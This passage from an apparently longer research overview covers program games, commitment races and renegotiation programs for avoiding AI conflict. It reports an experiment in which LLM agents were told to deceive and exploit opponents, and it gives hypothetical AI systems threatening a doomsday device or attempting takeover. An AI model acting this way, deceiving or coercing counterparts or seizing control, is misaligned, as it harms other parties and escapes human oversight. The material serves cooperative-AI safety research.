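Player 1 might be 90% sure that player 2 is flexible while knowing that her own program will receive an even split. She can still use her estimate when she writes the program, for instance by making it return Slot 1 whenever it receives that split. The formula also shows that player 1's choice of program affects player 2's response only through what τ₂ reveals about that choice.

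### Experiments with partial information

The same paper tests how partial information affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The players choose from eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, four that use simulation, DupocBot and CupodBot.

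Each program has a version adapted to partial information, which works out what it would do against every opponent its distribution allows. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, called the caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, that total must be at least 80%. This makes the adapted DupocBot exploitable, since the actual opponent may be one it would not cooperate with.

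The paper measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits. The experiments limit information about the opponent's identity in two ways. Programs tend to be hard to tell apart from behavioral information if they act alike against most opponents, and from syntactic information if their code is similar.

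The experiments vary transparency in steps of 0.01. At each step and caution level, they find all the equilibria, including those in which players randomize. They also simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioral information | Syntactic information |
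|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these values, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioral information, where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so information made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

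With full code, DupocBot was the only program that both players used at least some of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation in that setting, and DupocBot survived in all of them.

The exact thresholds depend on DupocBot's results against two of the simulating programs. These two pairings are among the nine unsettled ones, and the main analysis assumes that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs. If DupocBot does find them, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, and 959 of 1,000 populations reach full cooperation with full code, but there is no longer a single threshold for each caution level.

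None of these experiments involves bargaining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, information about the other program helps because a program can cooperate only if it predicts that the other will too. In the Scheduling Game, the players also have to agree on a slot, and the relabeled DupocBot and CupodBot failed to do so even with full access to each other's code. We therefore can't assume that greater transparency would reduce miscoordination the way it reduced defection.

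### Language models that read code

The proof-based results concern programs that people designed and analyzed by hand or with proof software. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code, and what programs they write when an opponent can read the code. The prediction test and half of the games use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other games use the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of her own color, but loses 2 if the other player takes it. Both players do well if each collects only her own color, so the Coin Game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, involves the temptation to exploit the other player rather than bargaining.

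In the prediction test, twelve models read the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. To check that models were not relying on familiar names, the researchers also tested them on versions of the programs with the comments removed and every name replaced by a random string. On these, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time.

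Asking the models to reason step by step helped considerably. Mistral Small's score, one of the weaker ones, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

However, the test is easier than predicting a response in a program game, because the opponent's moves are fixed in advance and the model doesn't have to consider how a program would react to reading the model's own code. A high score therefore does not show that a model could work out what DupocBot does against a copy of itself.

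In the games, agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program that received the opponent's code and then played ten rounds. The agents repeated this ten times, and before each rewrite they could read the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

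The researchers measured payoffs, program complexity, and how much each program relied on the opponent's code to make decisions. They also had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each program tried to exploit, counter, imitate or mislead its opponent. All three kinds of agent generally scored best against the cooperative kind, which the others exploited only moderately. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them.

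In a simulation based on these payoffs, more successful kinds of agent became more common. Agents that simply maximized their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations made up entirely of cooperative agents or entirely of deceptive agents were both stable.

Programs written in the first round used the opponent's code much more than later programs did. Yet GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to what the opponent had done before. The agents seem to have made most of their predictions between rounds, by studying the opponent's last program and the results, instead of writing programs that analyzed the new code as they ran. That approach depends on having another round to correct mistakes. In a program game with only one round, the program a player submits has to do any analysis of the opponent's actual code.

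## Looking at the opponent's program before committing

If Bob can read Alice's program before committing to his own, he can avoid a clash by picking one whose demands are compatible with hers. But DiGiovanni argues that Bob might decline to read her program even if doing so took no effort.

### Why Bob might not look

Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that both sides trust, and her program can detect whether Bob has read it. As before, Bob worries that she has added a clause that demands more if he read her program before locking in his own. He can foresee this clause without reading the program, so if he is willing to risk a conflict, he commits without looking.

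Alice adds the clause because she thinks someone who looks at her program is likely to concede. But looking is weak evidence that Bob will concede, since he might have read the program only to check that it halts. DiGiovanni notes that a better clause would depend on whether Bob let Alice's demands influence his choice, if she could detect that.

Alice can also wait until she sees Bob access the server and then commit to a program that always makes high demands, instead of using one that reacts to looking. DiGiovanni treats the two tactics as strategically equivalent. Waiting works only if Bob learns about her program before committing to his own, because otherwise her demand can't influence him.

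### An example with 100 units

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each gets 10 if their demands clash. If Bob looks, he always reaches an agreement. He gets 30 if Alice's program has the clause, to which he gives probability s, and 50 if it does not. Looking is therefore worth

30s + 50(1 − s) = 50 − 20s.

If he instead commits blind to demanding 50, he gets 50 with probability q and 10 otherwise, which is worth

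50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q.

Committing blind is better when 10 + 40q > 50 − 20s, or

q > 1 − s/2.

| Probability of the clause (s) | Value of looking | Bob commits blind if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 (never) |
| 0.2 | 46 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 |

When s is 0, committing blind can at best do as well as looking. As the clause becomes more likely, Bob needs less confidence that his demand will succeed in order to commit blind. He needs more if conflict is more destructive. If a clash gave him −50 instead of 10, the condition would be q > 1 − s/5, and even if Bob were certain of the clause, he would have to be more than 80% sure that his demand would succeed.

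The two probabilities are related because both concern the same unknown program. For example, suppose Bob thinks Alice has submitted one of three programs.

| Alice's program | Bob's payoff if he looks | Bob's payoff if he commits blind to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands 50 from everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Demands 70 if Bob looked, and 50 otherwise | 30 | 50 |
| Demands 70 from everyone | 30 | 10 |

Looking costs Bob 20 against the program with the clause and gains him 20 against the program that demands 70 from everyone. He should therefore commit blind if he thinks the clause is more likely than the unconditional demand. (The earlier formula gives the same answer if s covers both programs that demand 70 from someone who has looked.)

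Suppose he gives the three programs probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the table. Looking has an expected payoff of 38 and committing blind has one of 42, so he commits blind. If Alice's program turns out to demand 70 from everyone, he gets 10 when he could have had 30. His choice, like those of the two firm players in the Scheduling Game, was optimal *ex ante* but not *ex post*.

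DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that people often miss this distinction when they assume very intelligent agents would never fight. Fighting is always wasteful *ex post*, since some agreement would have left both sides better off, but each side's best strategy beforehand may still risk a fight. Bob could remove his uncertainty about Alice's commitment by waiting, but by then his own commitment could no longer influence hers.

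In the same essay, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and does not predict that aggressive demands will be the norm. Fair demands are generally safer because a wider range of agents will accept them. The argument is only that intelligence alone does not guarantee that agents will avoid catastrophic conflict.

### Why free information can hurt

Bob's reluctance to look seems to contradict a well-known theorem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a lone decision maker who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by collecting free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, as had Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

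The proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, and let E[u(a) | e] be the expected utility of action a given that evidence. Looking first is worth

Σ P(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e],

and choosing immediately is worth

maxₐ Σ P(e) × E[u(a) | e].

The first sum can't be smaller than the second, because it uses the best action for each piece of evidence, while the second has to use one action for all of them. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician L. J. Savage's intuition for this, that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

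The theorem holds for Bob if he is sure that Alice's program lacks the clause. In that case, looking at her program gains him 20 if she demands 70 from everyone, and makes no difference otherwise.

With the clause, the proof fails because the payoff from an action depends on whether Bob has looked. If he ignores what he read and demands 50, he gets 10 from the program with the clause, instead of the 50 he would have got without looking. Looking therefore rules out what might have been his best option, demanding 50 without having looked.

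Economists knew of similar cases long before anyone studied program games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two manufacturers who each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production is free. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 6 and earns 18, while the second does best by producing 3 and earns 9.

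The second firm would be better off if it could convince the first that it would produce 4 whatever it saw. But once the first firm has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the second firm only 8, so the first firm has no reason to believe that it would. Bob has the same difficulty after he looks. He would like Alice to expect him to insist on 50, but if she demands 70, he gets 30 by conceding and 10 by insisting.

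Information can also hurt a player when it isn't about the opponent. Wheeler works through an example by the economist Martin Osborne with two equally likely states of the world. Here is one version of the payoffs in the first state, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| **Player 1: B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

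In the second state, the M and R columns trade places. If neither player knows the state, M and R each earn player 2 an average of 0.75 against T and 1.5 against B. L earns 1 against T and 2 against B, so player 2 chooses L, player 1 chooses B, and both get 2. Now suppose player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this. Player 2 will pick R in the first state and M in the second. Player 1 would then get 0 from B, so player 1 switches to T, and player 2 gets only 1.5.

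Osborne concluded that information can hurt a player in a game when the other players know she has it, but can't hurt a lone decision maker. Wheeler disagrees about the lone decision maker, arguing that she can lose by learning if her beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow also doubt Good's theorem, and suggest replacing "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Looking is then rational only when it helps you do this. Bob wants his demand to depend on what Alice's program would accept from someone who had not looked. Reading the code may tell him this, but he will then have looked, so the answer will no longer apply to him.

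### Would the clause pay?

The argument against looking depends on Alice having a reason to include the clause. Suppose Bob has looked, and let r be the probability that he will concede to a demand of 70. If he doesn't concede, he insists on 50 and they clash. The clause then gives Alice an expected 70r + 10(1 − r), compared with 50 if she demands 50, so she does better with the clause when r > 2/3.

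If Bob is uncommitted and cares only about his share, he will concede, so r is close to 1 and the clause is worth including. Leaving the clause out would not make Bob more willing to look, because he can't see whether it is there until he has looked.

Bob could try to lower r by committing never to accept less than 50 before he looks. The clause would then reduce Alice's payoff by 40. But he would have to commit without knowing which program he faces. Against a program that demands 70 from everyone, he would get 10, the same as if he had never looked. In this example, the commitment removes the only possible benefit of looking.

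A milder precaution is to commit to accepting a demand of 70 with a probability just under 2/3. Alice would then expect less than 50 from demanding 70, so she would have no reason to do it. DiGiovanni discusses a general rule called the Fair Policy, under which a player makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are.

DiGiovanni objects that such a rule restrains Alice only if she knows about it and chooses her program in response. Bob considered not looking at her program because he feared that she would take advantage if he did, and she may have avoided learning about his commitments for the same reason. If she has already locked in a demand of 70, his rule gives him about 23 on average, less than the 30 he would have gotten by conceding.

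### Can Bob look in secret?

If Alice's program can't detect that Bob has looked, the clause never takes effect. Her program then treats him the same way whether or not he looks, so Good's theorem applies again.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, considers games in general and argues that the situations in which a player has information and lacks it should be compared within one larger game. Neyman shows that a player who alone becomes better informed then can't be worse off at equilibrium. The usual examples of harmful information instead compare the equilibria of two different games, one for each situation.

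Secrecy does not help Bob, however, if Alice expects him to look, and she has good reason to expect it when looking is free and undetectable. She can't tell whether he looked, so she has to make the same demand either way. By the same calculation as before, demanding 70 is better for her than demanding 50 if she thinks Bob is more than 2/3 likely to look and concede. Bob then reads her program and settles for 30.

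The clause let Alice demand 70 from a Bob who had looked at her program without risking a clash with one who had not. Without the clause, she can still demand 70, but she runs that risk. Bob's main problem is that she expects him to adapt to whatever she demands. To change that expectation, he would have to convince her that he has not looked and will not, for example by visibly closing the channel through which he could learn about her program.

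A promise from Alice not to penalize looking would have the same weakness, since she could keep it and still demand 70 from everyone. It would also be hard to verify. DiGiovanni considers a similar promise, in which one AI system agrees not to raise its demand if a second joins a procedure for avoiding conflict. To check that the first system kept its promise, the second would have to know what the first would have demanded if the second had not joined.

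### What if both wait?

If Alice also wants to look before committing, neither player has a program to read until one of them commits. Suppose the players split the 100 units equally if both wait until a deadline, and a player who commits early demands 70.

| | Bob commits to 70 | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice commits to 70** | 10, 10 | 70, 30 |
| **Alice waits** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Committing gains Alice 20 if Bob waits and loses her 20 if he commits, so she should commit whenever she thinks he is more likely than not to wait. Bob should reason the same way about her. If each is confident that the other will wait, both commit and clash.

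DiGiovanni points out that two agents who both keep their choices independent of each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The more each driver expects the other to swerve, the more reason she has to drive straight, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a closely related danger. Agents who choose purely by expected consequences will adapt to commitments they learn about, so each wants to commit before the others do. In their hurry, they may make commitments that turn out disastrously. For example, two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. If they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, they could be locked into a war when they meet.

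The order in such a race depends more on what the agents know than on when they commit. If an agent commits on Friday without knowing about a commitment made on Monday, the earlier commitment influences her no more than if she had committed first.

Some of this danger comes from haste, and agents can reduce it by committing more flexibly. One suggestion is that they be "updateless", meaning they act on the policy they would have wanted to commit to before learning what they now know. An updateless agent does not have to rush, because she can work out the best policy later and follow it as if she had chosen it at the start.

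DiGiovanni accepts that being updateless might prevent commitments that are simply ill-considered, if an agent can be updateless and convince others that she is. But such an agent would still have a reason to keep her demand independent of her opponent's, so two updateless agents could make incompatible demands.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on an agent being able to resist the other side's influence easily: "just don’t simulate the other until you commit". In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

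DiGiovanni finds the idea of a race helpful in some contexts, but says it has associations, such as speed, that the argument about looking does not need. Bob could spend years thinking before he commits, as long as he doesn't look at Alice's program first. The clause in her program penalizes him for looking, no matter when he commits.

### Economic models of attempted commitment

The idea that bargainers compete to commit themselves goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1956, he described bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it can't retreat from a favorable position. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, recalls Schelling's example of a union official who is more likely to lose the job after making a concession. This risk strengthens the official's position, because the employer can see that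 the official has a strong reason not to back down.

Schelling worked mostly through examples, and later economists built formal models. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each side makes a demand and only then learns, privately, how much it would lose by backing down. Both may make aggressive demands, each hoping that the other will have little to lose by backing down. If both would lose a lot, they fail to agree.

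Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) instead let chance decide whether an attempt to commit succeeds. For example, each attempt to commit to 70 units might succeed with probability 0.4. If only one player succeeds, she gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither succeeds, they split equally, and if both succeed, they clash and get 10 each. Alice then does better by trying, whether or not Bob tries, and the same is true of him. Both therefore try, and they clash 16% of the time.

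Dutta objects that in such a model, a player's ability to commit does not depend on what either side has demanded. In Dutta's own model, the players announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player decides whether to stick to hers or accept what the other has left her. A player who accepts incurs a penalty that grows with the amount she concedes. If both stick, they go to another round, and the delay reduces the value of any later agreement.

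The more one player demands, the less the other gets by backing down. Suppose Alice demands 70 of the 100 units and Bob demands 50, so their demands overlap by 20. A player who backs down gets what the other's demand leaves, minus 1.5 per unit of overlap, or 30 in this case. If both stick to their demands, each gets 10. Bob would get 30 − 30 = 0 by backing down, so he sticks. Alice would get 50 − 30 = 20, so she backs down.

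Dutta's model can produce delay, but the players always reach an efficient agreement in the end. They agree immediately if they coordinate away from any equilibrium that is worse for both than another one available to them. As the cost of backing down becomes very large, only one division survives this requirement. It satisfies

u₁/u₂ = γ × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, γ is player 1's cost of backing down relative to player 2's, and δ₁ and δ₂ measure their patience on a scale from 0 to 1. A player gets more if she is more patient or would find it more costly to back down. If the players are alike in both respects, their payoffs are equal.

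This favorable result depends on conditions that Alice and Bob may not meet. Dutta's players know each other's payoffs and costs, and each plays a best response to what the other actually does. They can also back down after seeing that their demands clash. Once Bob has committed to a program, he can back down only if he wrote that option into the program beforehand.

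## Programs that back down and programs that renegotiate

Bob could also not read Alice's program and have his own program deal with incompatible demands. The simplest such program lowers its demand whenever the two conflict.

### Backing down after a clash

Suppose again that Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and that each gets 10 if their demands clash. Bob is choosing between a program that always demands 50 and one that demands 50 but drops to 30 after a clash. He thinks Alice has submitted one of three programs, with probabilities f, h and e.

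| Alice's program | Probability | Bob's payoff if firm | Bob's payoff if he backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 50 from everyone | f | 50 | 50 |
| Demands 70 from everyone | h | 10 | 30 |
| Demands 70 from programs that back down, and 50 from others | e | 50 | 30 |

Standing firm is worth 50f + 10h + 50e to Bob, and backing down is worth 50f + 30h + 30e. The difference is 20e − 20h, so he should stand firm if e is greater than h. f doesn't matter, because both of his programs get 50 from an Alice who asks for only 50.

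For example, if f = 0.5, h = 0.2 and e = 0.3, Bob expects 42 from standing firm and 40 from backing down, so he stands firm despite a 20% chance of a clash. If a clash gave him −50 instead of 10, standing firm against the program that demands 70 from everyone would give him 80 less than backing down, and he would stand firm only if e were more than four times h.

Bob faced the same payoffs when he considered looking at Alice's program first. But Alice now has a stronger reason to include the clause, because her program can read the concession in Bob's code. If he looked first, she could only guess whether he would concede. With the clause, she gets 70 against the program that backs down and 50 against the firm one, and neither of her other two programs does better against either. If Bob thinks she is preparing for these two programs, he should expect e to be high.

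The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, describes the same difficulty. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to drop the demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But each might expect the other to exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so keep its commitment unconditional.

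### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a different kind of program, which can soften a clash without offering to concede. A renegotiation program has two parts. The first is a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted. The second is a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players and better for at least one. Given an opponent's program, it runs as follows:

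1. Check whether the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and return the result.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome. If they give the same new outcome, play one's own part of it.
4. If they give different outcomes, play one's own part of the default outcome.

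Suppose both renegotiation functions in the Scheduling Game replace every missed meeting with a meeting in Slot 3 and leave other outcomes unchanged. If the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", the programs predict a missed meeting in step 2, find that the functions' outputs match in step 3, and both return Slot 3. The table shows the payoffs for each pair of defaults, using the firm and flexible programs from before.

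| | Player 2's default is firm | Player 2's default is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's default is firm** | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1's default is flexible** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Without renegotiation, both players got nothing in the top left and bottom right cells. Renegotiation doesn't change the other two cells, because the flexible default still gives way to the firm one.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to all players' strategies that leaves no player worse off, whatever the original strategies were. In a program game, a transformation f of the players' programs is a safe Pareto improvement if

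U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every pair of programs p,

where the inequality holds for each player's payoff, and at least one player does strictly better for some pair. Any renegotiation function meets this condition if both players adopt it.

A safe Pareto improvement only has to produce a better outcome than the clash would have, and that outcome can still be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both systems attempt a takeover and B does not trigger the device. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a gentler example, in which two countries about to fight over a territory hold a lottery for it instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its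 chance of winning the war.

### Demanding more from a program that renegotiates

The clause that exploited Bob's willingness to back down does not work against a renegotiation program. Suppose Bob's default is to demand 50 firmly, and Alice's program demands 70 from programs that renegotiate and 50 from all others.

If Alice's program is not a renegotiation program, Bob's program stops at step 1 and runs its default. The demands of 70 and 50 clash, and Alice gets 10 instead of the 50 she would have had from Bob's default alone. If her program is a renegotiation program with the clause in its default, step 2 pairs her default with Bob's default, which does not renegotiate. The clause therefore never takes effect, and Alice and Bob split the units equally. DiGiovanni makes the general point that an opponent who demands more from the renegotiation program than from its default is disqualified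 from the renegotiation.

Alice could still submit the clause, and then Bob would lose 40 from the clash too. He has to choose his program without knowing hers, so he needs to consider how likely this is. Suppose renegotiating after a clash would give each of them 30 instead of 10. Let g be the probability that Alice's program clashes with Bob's default and accepts this improvement, and x the probability that it punishes renegotiation. If Bob adds renegotiation to his default, he gains 20g and loses 40x on average, so adding it is worthwhile only if g is more than twice x.

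An opponent may also punish renegotiation by accident. In the Scheduling Game, player 2's flexible program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 puts "always Slot 1" inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so player 2's program returns Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. To avoid this, player 2's program would have to check for a firm default inside a longer program.

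### When players prefer to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out both kinds of punishment with a condition on players' beliefs, which they call Assumption 4. Let p₁ be a renegotiation program with default d₁, and let p₂ be any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. If the two programs do not renegotiate to the same outcome, then:

- p₂(p₁) = p₂(d₁). Player 2's program responds to the renegotiation program as it would to the default alone.
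- d₁(p₂) = d₁(d₂), if p₂ is a renegotiation program with default d₂ and player 1 would submit d₁ in some subjective equilibrium. Player 1's own default does not punish renegotiation either.

Their argument for this assumption is that a renegotiation program behaves exactly like its default when no renegotiation takes place. It would be odd to respond differently to two programs that behave the same way toward you.

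Under this assumption, their Proposition 2 shows that players can always add renegotiation without expecting to lose by it. Take any subjective equilibrium, in which each program is best given its owner's beliefs, and suppose that player 1's program does not renegotiate. Turn it into a renegotiation program with the original as its default. The proof compares the old and new programs against each program that player 1 thinks possible:

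| Player 2's program | Result of the change for player 1 |
|---|---|
| Does not renegotiate | Same payoff, because player 1's default runs and player 2's program responds as before |
| Renegotiates to a different outcome | Same payoff, because both defaults run as before |
| Renegotiates to the same outcome | At least as good, because the new outcome improves on the default |

The new program does at least as well in every row, so its expected payoff is at least as high whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to the rows. The new programs therefore also form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs.

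However, player 1 is indifferent if she is sure she is in one of the first two rows. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume, to conclude that players will renegotiate, that a player who expects the same payoff either way prefers the program that leaves more room for coordination. Proposition 2 concerns only whether a player renegotiates, so it does not ensure that two players will choose the same improvement.

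### Choosing among improvements

In the Scheduling Game, player 1 might replace a missed meeting with Slot 1, and player 2 might replace it with Slot 2. Both players prefer either slot to not meeting, but their renegotiation functions don't match, so the defaults run and they don't meet. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, two countries disagree about a lottery because one will accept only odds weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, and the other will accept only even odds.

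Players can reduce this risk by having their programs accept a set of outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Suppose player 1's program accepts Slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than Slot 1 for either player, and player 2's program does the same with Slot 2. The best outcome in the overlap is then Slot 3. If player 2's program also accepts Slot 1, player 1 can get Slot 1, her favorite.

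The players need to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to bargain over it, because a player who dislikes a rule can narrow the set of outcomes her program accepts so that the rule picks the one another rule would have picked. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, where the players need to use the same language but don't care which.

A fixed set can still prevent its owner from getting a better deal. Suppose player 1's program accepts only outcomes worth at least 2 to her, and she is considering adding Slot 3. Player 2's program might accept only Slot 3, or it might also accept a lottery with a 60% chance of Slot 1, a 20% chance of Slot 3 and a 20% chance of no meeting. The lottery is worth 2 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2.

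| Player 2's program accepts | Payoffs if player 1 leaves out Slot 3 | Payoffs if player 1 adds Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 only | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 3 or the lottery | 2, 0.8 | 1, 1 if the rule selects Slot 3 |

Adding Slot 3 raises player 1's payoff by 1 in the first row and may lower it by 1 in the second. She can avoid the loss with a conditional set that includes Slot 3 only when the programs would otherwise fail to agree.

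The full procedure, Algorithm 2 in the paper, uses these conditional sets. Each program first works out the default outcome. It then determines which improvements each side would accept, given the other side's rule for choosing its set. If the two sets overlap, the selection rule picks the outcome. Otherwise, the defaults run.

### A floor under each player's payoff

With conditional sets, DiGiovanni and colleagues can set a minimum on each player's payoff, equal to the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. The paper calls this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's worst efficient outcome is Slot 2, and player 2's is Slot 1. Each gives that player 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same payoffs the players get from meeting in Slot 3.

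To reach the floor, each player adds certain outcomes to her set. Player 1 adds those that satisfy two conditions:

- They give player 2 exactly what player 2 would otherwise have gotten, or player 2's floor if that is higher.
- They give player 1 at least what she would otherwise have gotten, and at least her own floor.

The paper calls these outcomes player 1's Pareto meet projection. If the programs would otherwise miss the meeting, player 1 adds Slot 3, Slot 1 and every lottery between the two to its list. Each of these gives player 2 a payoff of exactly 1. Player 2 adds Slot 3, Slot 2 and every lottery between them. Slot 3 is the only outcome on both lists, so the players meet then.

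Theorem 3 generalizes this to cases where players can use lotteries, their beliefs satisfy a condition called Assumption 8, and the selection rule is "transitive". A transitive rule leaves no one worse off when the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the outcome it originally selected. Under these conditions, if some player gets less than her floor in a subjective equilibrium and every player then adds her projection, the new programs form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least her floor.

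The proof is again by cases on player 2's program. If it accepts none of the outcomes that player 1 adds, the outcome stays the same. If it accepts some of them and the programs would have agreed without them, a transitive rule keeps player 1 at least as well off. If it accepts some and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, they now settle on one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for her as the default. Player 1 therefore never expects to lose by adding her projection. The same is true of player 2, and once both have added their projections, the sets overlap at a point that gives each player at least her floor.

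Here too the players may be indifferent. If player 1 is sure that player 2's program will accept Slot 1, adding only Slot 1 is as good for her as adding the whole projection. But if she adds only Slot 1 and player 2 adds only Slot 2, they still fail to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players will choose the larger set if they expect to lose nothing by it.

The theorem's floor protects against the most destructive conflicts but may leave milder ones as they are. If Alice and Bob can divide the 100 units in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing while the other gets everything, so the floor is 0. This protects them from a clash that would give each −50, but it doesn't help if a clash would give each 10, because 10 is already above the floor.

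### Why players might offer no more than the floor

If it is safe to offer Slot 3 after a clash, player 1 might consider offering something better for both, such as a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2. But player 2 might respond by accepting less.

Suppose player 1 accepts only the lotteries between Slots 3 and 1, and thinks there is a 60% chance that player 2's program will accept Slot 1 and a 40% chance that it will accept nothing better for her than Slot 3. She expects 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2. If she also accepts the coin toss, player 2 has a reason to stop accepting Slot 1, because a program that refuses it can get 2 from the coin toss instead of 1 from Slot 1. Player 1 would then get at most 2 from a program that would otherwise have given her 3. Even if every program settled for the coin toss, she would expect only 2, which is less than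 2.2.

Adding the lotteries between Slots 3 and 1 does not create this incentive, since none of them gives player 2 more than 1. This is the reasoning behind Assumption 8, which has two parts:

- A program that does not use conditional sets responds to one that does as it would respond to that program's default.
- If player 1 adds her projection to her set, player 2's program either accepts the same outcomes as before or also accepts some of those she added. It does not remove any.

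The first part extends Assumption 4 to the new kind of program. The second part lets player 1 add her projection without worrying that player 2 will bargain harder in response.

The theorem also cannot guarantee much more than the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some beliefs satisfy all its conditions and still leave both players barely above the floor, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and must improve the outcome in every round. In the Scheduling Game, each player might think the other will most likely end up offering her 2.95. Since the payoffs in an efficient outcome add up to 4, she needs to offer only 1.05 in return, and she can reach that offer in tiny steps. If both players reason this way, each offers 1.05 expecting 2.95, and both end up with about 1.05.

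### Rabin's model of communication

In *A Model of Pre-game Communication*, Rabin (1994) had already found the same floor in a model without programs, where two players talk before they play a game with known payoffs. If they talk for long enough and are in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in her worst efficient Nash equilibrium. Rabin rejected the strong claims that communication always leads to an equilibrium, or always to an efficient one.

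Rabin used two solution concepts. In a negotiated equilibrium, the players know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomization, and the floor holds. In the weaker concept, negotiated rationalizability, the players may be wrong about each other, and the floor can fail. DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow players to be wrong, so their setting is closer to the weaker concept. Instead of requiring correct beliefs, they recover the floor by using programs that respond to each other's code and assuming that no one punishes the added outcomes.

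### Safe improvements without probabilities

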